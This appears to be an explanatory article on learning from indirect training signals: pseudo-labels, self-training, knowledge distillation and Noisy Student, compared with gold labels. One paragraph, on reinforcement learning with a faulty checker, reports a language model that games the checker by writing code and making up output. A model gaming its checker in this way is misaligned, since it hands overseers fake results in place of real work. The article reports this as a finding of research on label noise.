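# When indirect training signals outperform direct labels, and why that can mislead

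## Direct labels, indirect signals and fair comparisons between them

In supervised machine learning, a model learns a task from examples that pair an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or an arithmetic problem with its solution. An indirect training signal is a substitute for that answer, such as another model's guess or the answer that a model gives most often over many attempts at the same question. A model trained on substitutes often ends up worse than the same model trained on the right answers, but in several well-known experiments it did as well or better. How much such a result means depends on exactly what the experimenters compared.

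### Learning from labels

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Given an image of a handwritten digit, for example, a model outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. A training program looks up the image's label, which is a single digit, and computes a penalty called the loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled digit, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with more examples, often millions. Afterwards, the experimenters count the model's correct answers on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training.

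This procedure does the same arithmetic on a correct label, a mistaken one and another model's guess, without checking whether any of them is true. That is why indirect signals can stand in for labels. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models on mathematics and code, replaces the label with a score. The model writes several answers, a program compares each with an answer key or runs it against tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce the accepted answers.

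A gold label is the label an experiment treats as correct. It comes from an answer key, a measurement or careful human judgement, and it can still be wrong. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Two doctors agreed on a grade 55.4% of the time. When a doctor graded the same image again some time later, the two grades matched 70.7% of the time.

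Ordinary benchmarks do better than that, but they still contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had paid workers review flagged examples, with five workers per example. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for a collection of doodles.

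Answer keys for language models have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were right, because the key was incomplete or the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Such errors also spread, because benchmark makers reuse older benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules, uncorrected mistakes in source datasets, and questions with no single defensible answer. Expert review helps but can miss problems. After 14 experts rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) still points to an inconsistency in the revised version.

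### Teachers, students and their signals

The teacher is the model that supplies a training signal, and the student is the model that learns from it. For example, a large speech recogniser in a data centre can teach a small one on a phone. The teacher and student can also be the same model at two points in time. A pseudo-label is a model-generated label that is treated as correct during training. For example, a mail program might mark a message as spam and later learn from that mark as if the user had made it.

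Self-training means training a model on pseudo-labels from itself or from an earlier version of itself. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe it as one of the earliest methods for learning from partly labelled data and trace it to Scudder's work in the 1960s. A photo application might start from twenty labelled pictures of the family cat, pick out the cat in other pictures, add its confident guesses to the training set and train again. It repeats this loop until no unlabelled examples remain or none pass the confidence threshold. The threshold is needed because a model that labelled everything at once would only reproduce itself. Even with a threshold, an early wrong pseudo-label can shape the next model, which then makes more errors of the same kind.

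Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually its soft labels. A soft label gives a probability for every possible answer, whereas a hard label names only one. The phone's recogniser might learn from the larger one that a certain sound is "ship" with probability 0.7 and "sheep" with probability 0.25. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with pioneering a version of it. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists that earlier work, published in 2006 as "model compression", among several forerunners.

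Expert iteration alternates between search and practice. A chess player does one round by studying a position for an hour, finding the best move, and then drilling until they can spot it immediately. Similarly, a language model can write a hundred solutions to a problem and then train on the few that pass a filter.

Bootstrapped supervision builds the training signal from a model's own judgements, with few or no outside labels. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (David Yarowsky, 1995) used this method to train a program to distinguish the senses of a word. For "plant", the program began with 7,538 unlabelled occurrences and two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing". It labelled 82 occurrences near "life" as living things and 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. From the labelled occurrences, it learned that "equipment" and "employee"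 go with factories and "species" with living things. It then labelled the occurrences it could now classify with confidence, and repeated the process. An occurrence went back to the unlabelled pool if later evidence lowered its score, so the program could correct early mistakes.

Elicitation is getting a model to use an ability it already has. Similarly, a bilingual waiter who has been speaking English may switch to French when a guest says "bonjour", because he already knows the language. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hope that flawed supervision can work this way, because a weak supervisor doesn't need to teach a strong model anything new if it can bring out what the model has already learned. The difference between eliciting and teaching matters for every comparison with gold labels, because a signal can be good enough to elicit a skill but far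 too poor to teach it.

### What "better than direct labels" can mean

Researchers compare an indirect signal with a gold baseline, the same model trained on gold labels. The strictest comparison keeps the inputs and changes only the labels. Yarowsky ran one over twelve words. With identical contexts to learn from, the bootstrapped program reached 95.5% accuracy and the same algorithm with hand-made labels reached 96.1%. (The seeds for that run did take a person a couple of minutes per word to choose.)

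A looser comparison gives the student more inputs than the baseline. For example, a self-trained student is trained on the labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, while the baseline is trained only on the labelled ones. If the student performs better, the extra data was useful, and that may be all a practitioner needs to know. But this result does not show that pseudo-labels are better than gold labels. Testing that would require training the baseline on gold labels for the extra inputs too, and those labels usually do not exist.

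The student may also get more information from each label. A soft label that puts 0.8 on "7" and 0.15 on "1" shows that this 7 looks rather like a 1, which the hard label "7" leaves out, though it is just as correct. A student trained on soft labels can therefore beat the baseline even when its teacher is no more accurate than the hard labels.

A fair comparison holds fixed everything except the thing under test. The model has to be the same, since *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) found that a larger student did consistently better with the same teacher. For a claim about labels alone, both sides need the same inputs, the same number of them and the same side information. Yarowsky's best result, 96.5%, did not meet the last condition because it came from a version that also used the tendency of a word to keep one sense throughout a document. The supervised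 baseline, at 96.1%, did not have that information.

Tuning effort is easier to overlook. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) re-examined methods that add unlabelled images to a small labelled set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an earlier paper had reported that one such method cut the error rate from 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. Oliver and colleagues gave the plain supervised baseline and every rival method 1,000 tuning trials each, and the same method then cut the error rate from 20.26% to 16.37%, a gain of about 4 points instead of 22. They used a different network, so tuning may not explain the whole change, but the earlier baseline was probably under-tuned. They also found that a model trained first on a different labelled dataset, and then on the 4,000 labels alone, reached 12.09%, lower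 than any method that used the unlabelled images. More recently, *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) finds that large pretrained vision models still gain from unlabelled data if the method suits them. Its own self-training method combines pseudo-labels from several models.

Finally, the test labels have to be independent of the teacher, because a test that the teacher labelled measures agreement with the teacher. Independent labels also contain errors, which can make small leads unreliable. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the leading systems in Yarowsky's field now score within a point of one another, and that their order depends on the few percent of gold annotations that are wrong. Yarowsky's lead of 0.4 points would be well within that one-point spread. When *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a test that asks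 yes-or-no questions about objects in images, some models dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

### Beating the teacher and beating the gold baseline

The claims "the student surpassed its teacher" and "the student surpassed direct labels" can each be true without the other, but they sound alike and people confuse them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Gold baseline |
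|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues: digits, soft labels from a larger network | 99.33 | 99.26 | 98.54 |
| Guan and colleagues: digits, half the labels randomly wrong | 50 | 97.71 | 98.99 |
| Burns and colleagues: photographs, labels from an older, weaker network | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 |

Hinton and colleagues' student made 74 mistakes, slightly more than its teacher and about half the gold baseline's 146. Even this comparison favours the student, because its teacher had trained with strong regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) and on images shifted by up to two pixels. The baseline had neither, so some of the student's advantage may come from training methods that could have helped the baseline directly.

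The other two students far outperformed their teachers but still did worse than models trained on gold labels. (The "teacher" in Guan and colleagues' study was a program that corrupted true labels.) When nobody can supply gold labels, the comparison with the teacher is the one that matters. Someone deciding whether to pay for labels needs to know how the student compares with a model trained on gold labels, which can't be inferred from its improvement over a poor teacher.

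### Random and systematic error

A student can be right more often than the labels it was trained on, depending on the pattern of mistakes in those labels. Suppose 1,000 items are numbered in order of some measurement, and every item above 500 is truly positive. The student picks the single threshold that disagrees with the fewest training labels and calls every item above it positive.

We now make two copies of the labels, each 80% correct. In the random set, we flip 200 labels chosen at random. In the rule set, we flip the labels of items 501 to 700, so that they all become negative. The table shows how many of the student's predictions differ from each set's labels at several thresholds. For the random set, these counts are averages over many draws.

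| Threshold | Disagreements, random set | Disagreements, rule set | Mistakes against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 260 | 300 | 100 |
| 500 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 600 | 260 | 100 | 100 |
| 700 | 320 | 0 | 200 |

With the random set, the true threshold fits best. Moving it from 500 to 600 changes the prediction for 100 items. About 20 of them have flipped labels, which the student now matches, but about 80 have correct labels, which it no longer matches, so it matches about 60 fewer labels overall. In general, if each label flips with probability *p* and the threshold is *k* items away from the truth, the expected number of disagreements is 1000*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*k*, which is smallest at *k* = 0 as long as *p* is below one half. Chance may move the best threshold by a few places in a particular set, but the student still ends up close to 100% correct after learning from labels that were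 80% correct.

With the rule set, the best threshold is 700. It matches every training label but gets 200 items wrong. The student has learned the labeller's rule, and more examples of the same kind would only reinforce the threshold of 700.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved a general form of the condition. The chance of a flip may vary between inputs, but if it stays below one half for every input, the best possible classifier is the same for the corrupted labels as for the clean ones. If the 200 flips were spread at random among the 500 items nearest the threshold, as they might be with human labellers who make mistakes on hard cases, each of those items would have a 40% chance of a wrong label, and 500 would still be the best threshold. The rule set breaks the condition because the chance is 100% for items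 501 to 700, although the average over all items is the same 20%. The error rate alone therefore does not determine the damage, which occurs when most labels are wrong for a group of items that the student can recognise.

Neural networks behave much like the threshold student, within limits. Guan and colleagues replaced 80% of the MNIST training labels with random wrong digits, and their network still misclassified only 8.23% of the test images. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled images for every clean one, and their network stayed above 90% accuracy because the random labels roughly cancel out. Biased errors also did little harm, as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin. Noisier training sets required more clean examples, however. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed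 about 2,000 clean examples with 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

Burns and colleagues directly compared two sets of equally accurate labels for the same science questions. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random flips, but gained little when they came from a weaker model that it could imitate perfectly. A large network, unlike a single threshold, can also memorise individual exceptions. Burns and colleagues often saw students improve at first and then begin to copy the weaker model's errors.

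In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, so it can drift towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final score much the same. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the score fell almost to zero, as the model began writing code and making up its output.

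Nobody could detect the error from the rule set alone, because a true threshold of 700 would produce exactly the same 1,000 labels. Im and Grigas (2023) analyze such input-dependent errors in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* and conclude that learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data. A few gold labels for items between 501 and 700 would expose the error, but the student would get a perfect score on a test set labeled by the same rule.

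## Distillation: a teacher's probabilities in place of true labels

Student models trained on another model's probabilities have often outperformed the same students trained on gold labels, even though the teacher makes systematic mistakes, much like the flipped labels of items 501 to 700. The advantage is largest when the student has few labelled examples. However, a better average score can hide losses on inputs that the teacher handles badly.

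### The loss and its temperature

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits *z* into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Hinton and colleagues put an extra number into this function, the temperature *T*:

probability of class *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

At *T* = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher *T* moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose a teacher's logits for a photograph of a BMW are 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005, so a student trained on them learns almost exactly what it would learn from the hard label. At *T* = 5 they are 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the wrong answers now noticeably affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities hold much of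 what a teacher has learned. In their example, which used these three objects, a BMW is rarely mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

The student computes its own probabilities at the same temperature, and its loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − *α*) × H(gold label, student at *T* = 1) + *α* × *T*² × H(teacher at *T*, student at *T*)

H is the cross-entropy, the average of the student's negative log-probabilities over the classes, weighted by the target's probabilities. With a hard label, only the labelled class counts, which gives the usual loss. The weight *α* sets how much the student imitates the teacher, and at *α* = 1 the student gets no gold labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the soft term's gradient by a factor of roughly *T*², and multiplying by *T*² compensates for this. After training, the student runs at *T* = 1.

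Experimenters often keep *α* below one, which leaves some weight on the gold labels, so an improvement credited to soft labels may come from soft and gold labels together.

### Students that beat gold labels

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a digit recogniser, where it halved the baseline's errors, and on a version of the speech model behind Android voice search. For the speech model, they trained ten networks of the same design on about 2,000 hours of English and averaged their predictions. They trained another network on both these averages and the true labels. A network trained on the true labels alone classified 58.9% of the short audio frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten networks together and 60.8% for the distilled network. The word error rate improved less, from 10.9% to 10.7%.

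With only 3% of the recordings, students reached 44.5% accuracy using gold labels and 57.0% using soft labels. This gap is much bigger, but the teacher had trained on all the recordings, so its soft labels carried information from the other 97%, which the student trained on gold labels never had. An experiment with digits shows how much information soft labels can carry. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. When they raised the one parameter that controls its overall tendency to answer "3", it missed only 14. They chose the size of this correction on the test set, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. The student had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

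These teachers were larger than their students or combined several networks. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) removed that advantage by training a network on gold labels, then training a new network of the same design on the first one's outputs for the same images. The teacher is also the gold-label baseline, so a student that beats its teacher has also beaten training on gold labels. The table gives percentage error rates for four sizes of DenseNet, an image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

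| Parameters | Gold labels (teacher) | Teacher's outputs | Outputs and gold labels | Outputs, wrong classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 |
| 16 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 |
| 22 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 |
| 50 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 |

All four students beat their teachers, and adding the true labels back made all four slightly worse. The exact numbers depend partly on chance. When Furlanello and colleagues retrained the smallest student from a different random starting point, its error was 17.61 instead of 16.95, which halved its gain over the teacher. But the repeat runs also beat the teacher at every size, so the effect looks real.

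On CIFAR-10, five of eight students improved and three got slightly worse. Two small language models improved only when the gold labels stayed in the loss. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the language models needed these labels because their teachers did not come close to fitting the training labels perfectly, whereas the image teachers almost did.

The last column of the table shows a test of the BMW explanation. The experimenters kept the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly shuffled the others among the remaining classes, so "carrot" might get the probability meant for "garbage truck". This destroyed the information about which classes resemble each other, yet between a quarter and three fifths of the gain remained. The information about resemblance therefore helps, but so does something else about soft labels.

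A born-again student also requires a second full training run. Furlanello and colleagues trained several successive generations and averaged their predictions, which reduced the error to 14.9%. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10, averaging networks trained independently on gold labels worked better than averaging born-again generations. For anyone who has the compute to run several networks at once, training them independently may be a better use of it.

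Distillation from a stronger teacher remains a dependable way to improve small models. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled six teachers into each of five small students to identify which particle jets, or sprays of particles, came from a top quark. They fixed *T* = 2 and *α* = 0.7 in advance for every pair. All 30 distilled students ranked jets better than the same models trained on gold labels alone. With the best teacher, the simplest student let through over a third fewer background jets when set to keep half of the top-quark jets. The weakest teacher improved even students that already outperformed it, though all the distilled students also trained on the gold labels.

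### Trading variance for bias

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, attribute the benefit to the randomness of individual labels. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a disease. The student should output 0.7 for such a scan, but each gold label is either 1 or 0. These labels are right on average, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A teacher that outputs 0.65 for every such scan is always slightly wrong, but its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is 84 times smaller than the average squared error of a single gold label.

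A student with more than 84 labelled patients of this kind does better with gold labels than with the teacher's probabilities. The average of *n* independent gold labels has a variance of 0.21/*n*, which falls to 0.0025, the teacher's squared error, at *n* = 84. With 1,000 patients, the squared error from gold labels is about a twelfth of the teacher's. The teacher's error stays at 0.0025 however many scans it labels, because it is a bias, which averaging does not remove.

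The same thing happens in the loss. If a student outputs 0.7 for one of these patients, its loss is 0.36 when the label is 1 and 1.20 when the label is 0. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is always 0.61, the average of those two values weighted by how often each label occurs. Soft labels that match the true probabilities leave the expected loss unchanged but remove the variation caused by which label happened to occur. When the input leaves no doubt about the label, there is no such variation, so soft labels have no advantage of this kind.

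A real teacher's probabilities differ from the true ones. Menon and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a student's training loss and its true expected loss. One part of the bound varies inversely with the number of examples. The other depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and does not shrink with more examples.

The best teacher is therefore the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones, which may not be the most accurate teacher. Menon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with teachers that gave the same answers but exaggerated or flattened their probabilities to different degrees. The student did best with the undistorted teacher. They also trained CIFAR-100 teachers with 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but the best student came from the 14-layer teacher,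 whose probabilities fitted the test labels best. On this account, temperature helps because it corrects a teacher's overconfidence. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) likewise reports that teachers closer to the true probabilities produced students that were more accurate and varied less late in training.

In the jet experiments, stronger teachers almost always produced better students. This need not contradict the previous point, because Agarwal and colleagues measured a teacher's strength by how well its scores rank the jets, which depends on more than whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold.

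A language model used as a teacher adds noise because it can give different answers to the same question. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows for linear regression that the variance of the targets falls as 1/*k* when *k* teacher responses are averaged per input, just as it does when gold labels are averaged. Averaging does not change the teacher's bias.

The statistical account has gaps. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that a less variable loss does not by itself explain better accuracy. In the patient example, a student that only has to answer yes or no would give the same answer for 0.65 and 0.7. The paper cites later work that fills in this step by linking a classifier's error rate to its cross-entropy with the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues also assume that teacher and student train on separate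 examples, but a born-again student trains on the same images as its teacher.

### Why a model can learn from its own copy

When teacher and student share a design and a training set, the student has no new information. One explanation for its improvement is that distillation adds regularisation. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett analysed this in 2020, and *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) summarises their finding that each round of distillation further shrinks the components of the learned function, which can reduce overfitting.

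Ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, illustrates this. The penalty multiplies the fitted coefficient in each direction of the data by 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is larger in directions where the inputs vary less. With *c* = 0.1 the teacher keeps 91% of the coefficient, and with *c* = 4 it keeps 20%. A student that fits the teacher's predictions with the same penalty applies the factor again, which leaves 83% and 4%. Random label errors distort the coefficients most in directions where the inputs vary little, so shrinking those coefficients often helps. But if those directions hold real signal, the student loses it, and enough rounds would shrink every coefficient to nearly zero.

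Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, added random label errors to this setting. In their analysis, a higher *α* reduces the variance from the errors but increases the bias, so the best *α* rises with the amount of noise and can exceed 1. At *α* = 1.5, for example, the given labels have a weight of −0.5 in the loss, so training pushes the student away from them. They retrained the last layer of image classifiers with 30% or 50% of the labels corrupted, and on several datasets values above 1 beat all values up to 1. When the labels were clean, a student trained on the teacher's outputs alone showed no gain.

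They also proved that a student can correct its teacher's mistakes. In one version of their setting, when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are flipped at random, the student is always right, while the teacher's accuracy equals the share of correct labels. With 40% flipped, the student scores 100% and the teacher 60%. Examples of a class resemble each other, so the correctly labelled majority raises the probability that the teacher gives to a mislabelled example's true class, but not above one half. The student trains on these probabilities, and the same effect raises its own above one half. With few flips the teacher is already perfect, and with too many both fail. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal resemblance within each class, none between classes, and random flips, so it doesn't apply to a labeller who is consistently wrong about particular items, such as items 501 to 700.

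Some of this benefit is available without a teacher. Das and Sanghavi compared self-distillation with ridge regression using the best possible penalty. Self-distillation still did better when most of the signal lay in the strong directions, but they also constructed cases where it gave no improvement at any noise level. Correcting label noise also doesn't easily explain born-again networks, which improved on an ordinary dataset with no added noise.

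These analyses let the student reuse the teacher's training data. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, ask what happens when that data is gone and the student gets only new inputs and the teacher's predictions for them. A student trained this way can be worse than its teacher, for instance when the teacher's penalty was already too strong and the student shrinks the coefficients further. They therefore combine the two models, giving the student's prediction a weight *w* and the teacher's a weight 1 − *w*. The best weight for ridge regression is

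*w* = (*R* − *C*) / *D*

where *R* is the teacher's mean squared error, *C* is the average product of the two models' errors, and *D* is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The combination then has an error of *R* − (*R* − *C*)²/*D*. Say the teacher's error is 1.00, the student's is 1.10 and *C* is 0.95. Then *D* is 0.20, the best weight is 0.25, and the combined error is 0.9875, so even a student worse than its teacher can improve on it.

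Dang and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the best combination beats the teacher at almost every choice of the two penalties. The difficulty is finding *w*. Anyone can compute *D* from predictions alone, but *R* − *C* depends on the true answers, and its sign determines whether the combination should move towards the student or away from it. They prove that unlabelled data is not enough to determine this sign, but a small set of gold labels is.

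### Where gold labels catch up

The example of the 84 patients suggests that soft labels should help most when gold labels are scarce. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) with pairs of students that differed only in their training targets. The teacher had the same design as the students but trained on the full dataset, while the students trained on only a fraction of it. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-100. "Smoothed" labels are gold labels with a little probability spread evenly over the other classes, which makes them soft without adding information.

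| Share of the teacher's data | Gold labels | Smoothed gold labels | Teacher's soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 12.9 | 22.2 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 35.7 | 60.8 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 53.7 | 69.9 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 66.3 | 74.4 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

Training on 40% of the images with soft labels worked as well as training on all of them with gold labels. Label smoothing gained about half a point at every training-set size, so softness alone does not explain the effect.

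However, the student with 10% of the images has benefited indirectly from all the gold labels, because its teacher trained on them. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) isolated this effect by having a small network memorise points with random labels from three classes, so no pattern could help predict a missing label. A student trained on the network's soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining points right, while a student trained on hard labels got about 30%, which is close to chance. Soft labels can carry information about examples the student has never seen, and a teacher can even pass on traits unrelated to the task. This is a reason to use a good teacher if one already exists, but it also means that the top rows of the table compare different amounts of information as well as different kinds of label.

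When Lanzillotta and colleagues used an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 to give students more examples than their teacher had seen, students trained on true labels overtook distilled ones, whose accuracy levelled off slightly above the teacher's. The crossover came sooner for students larger than their teachers. In a separate test, the teachers were networks pretrained on a large image collection, with only the last layer adapted to the new task. On 1,020 pictures of flowers, students scored 41.4% with distillation and 35.8% with true labels, while the teacher scored 86.6%. On 75,750 pictures of food, students scored 75.1% with distillation and 81.8% with true labels, while the teacher scored 70.8%.

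Many projects can obtain only a few gold labels and must decide where to use them. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Accelerating interatomic potential development through student-driven exploration and reliability-aware distillation*, which studies models that predict the forces between atoms. Their gold labels came from density functional theory, a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. They fine-tuned a teacher on ten labelled crystal structures of aluminium oxide and had it label 60 liquid or glassy structures, for which its errors were much larger. They then ran the quantum-mechanical calculation for ten of the 60. When they replaced the teacher's labels for those ten structures with the calculated ones, the student's force error was about 7.5% higher than that of a student with gold labels for all 70 structures. When they instead added the ten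 results to the teacher's training set and had the updated teacher relabel everything, the gap fell to 0.2%.

Updating the teacher also improved its labels for the 50 structures that nobody had calculated, whereas replacing a label corrects only that example. A student trained only on the 20 gold-labelled structures did worse, so the teacher's labels were still useful. The result comes from one material, and both models had extensive pretraining, but the reasoning should apply wherever a teacher's errors have a common cause that a few examples can correct.

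Finding out which labels need correcting is harder. Dong and colleagues tried a common method, in which they trained four teachers and accepted a label when the teachers agreed. Even at the strictest threshold, 27.8% of the accepted liquid and glassy structures had large errors, compared with 0.67% of the crystals. All four teachers had learned from the same ten crystals, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right about other structures. The researchers' own method instead checks how closely a structure resembles the teacher's training data.

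### Losses on rare classes and subgroups

A teacher's errors are rarely spread evenly, and the gains from distillation are uneven too. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled an image network into a copy of itself on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Compared with training on true labels, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.6 points. ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class, so the loss is about 13 images and could be chance in a single run. But the ten worst classes lost accuracy in all six combinations of teacher and student sizes that the researchers tried.

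Distillation caused no such harm on the ordinary versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Lukasik and colleagues removed images from some CIFAR-100 classes until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, distillation raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.5 points. Distillation did no damage when they thinned CIFAR-10 the same way, so rarity alone isn't enough to cause the harm. The harm appears when the teacher has learned a class badly and gives confident wrong answers for it.

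Distillation can also make a model less accurate for some groups of people. Lukasik and colleagues distilled a model that predicts from census-type data whether someone earns at least $50,000. Distillation raised its overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. Someone who checked only the overall accuracy would have missed these losses.

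They proposed two remedies. AdaAlpha gives each class its own *α*, based on how confidently and correctly the teacher classifies held-out examples of that class. If the teacher is wrong on average for a class, *α* drops to zero and the student learns that class only from gold labels. AdaMargin changes the loss to penalize the student more for confusing a class that is hard for the teacher with an easier one.

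On ImageNet, with a larger network than before, ordinary distillation lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes from 23.6% to 22.0%, and each remedy raised it to 23.2%. On the thinned-out CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha beat gold labels on average (48.6% against 43.2%) and on the worst ten classes (4.2% against 2.3%), though accuracy on those classes was still very poor. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, AdaAlpha did not improve accuracy on the worst hundred classes, which stayed at 1.1%, compared with 1.4% for gold labels. AdaMargin's training failed on the last two datasets. Both remedies use held-out gold labels to identify where the teacher is unreliable, and the rarest classes had only a couple of examples available for this.

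## Noisy Student: 300 million machine-labelled images

A teacher can also label images that have no gold label. In 2019 a group at Google used this idea to set a new accuracy record on ImageNet with a system called Noisy Student. The student scored 2.9 points higher than the same network trained only on gold labels. However, it trained on tens of millions of extra images and kept all the gold labels, so its lead came from additional inputs and not from better labels on the same inputs.

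### The training loop

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* describes four steps:

1. Train a teacher on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled images. The first teacher was EfficientNet-B7, an image network with 66 million parameters.
2. Use the teacher to produce soft labels for images from JFT, a collection of about 300 million photographs. JFT has labels of its own, which the researchers ignored.
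3. Train a student at least as large as the teacher on both sets of images, with noise added during training.
4. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The researchers filtered out most of the JFT images before training the student. A small network trained on ImageNet guessed a class for every image, and the researchers discarded images whose guesses had a confidence of 0.3 or less. For each class, they kept up to 130,000 images with the highest confidence, and they duplicated some images in classes that had fewer. This left 130 million training images, 81 million of them distinct.

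The program added noise by distorting each image at random and by switching off random units and skipping random layers in the student. The teacher labelled clean images with its whole network running, so the student had to reproduce the teacher's answers from distorted images, using only part of its own network.

The students were EfficientNet-L2 networks with 480 million parameters. Their top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label) was 87.6% in the first round, 88.1% in the second and 88.4% in the third. The same network reached 85.5% when trained on gold labels alone.

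The gain was much larger on ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 photographs on which earlier models did very badly. The researchers report a rise in accuracy from 61.0% to 83.7%, but the lower score came from a different network, trained on 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images. EfficientNet-L2 scored 49.6% without the Noisy Student method, so the method added about 34 points. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, but errors on that scale could not account for a 34-point gain.

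### Where the gain came from

Small networks trained on the pseudo-labelled images alone did clearly worse than those trained on gold labels alone. The smallest, EfficientNet-B0, scored 72.6% instead of 77.3%. Training it on both gave 77.9%. The researchers blame the drop on the difference between JFT's photographs and ImageNet's. Since the images and the labels changed together, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the drop came from the labels.

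The closest thing to a comparison on the same images is BiT-L, a network trained on JFT with JFT's own rough labels and then adapted to ImageNet. It reached 87.5% accuracy, slightly below Noisy Student, despite having almost twice as many parameters. But the two systems differ in design and training as well as labels.

To test the effect of noise, the researchers used EfficientNet-B5 as both teacher and student, and removed noise only from the student's pseudo-labelled images. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent. The researchers also used different kinds of image distortion for the two columns, so the baselines differ.

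| Training | 1.3 million extra images | 130 million extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Noisy Student | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Without image distortion | 83.6 | 84.6 |
| Without any noise | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| With noise in the teacher too | 83.7 | 84.4 |

With the smaller set, removing the noise removed the whole gain. With the larger set, about a quarter of it remained.

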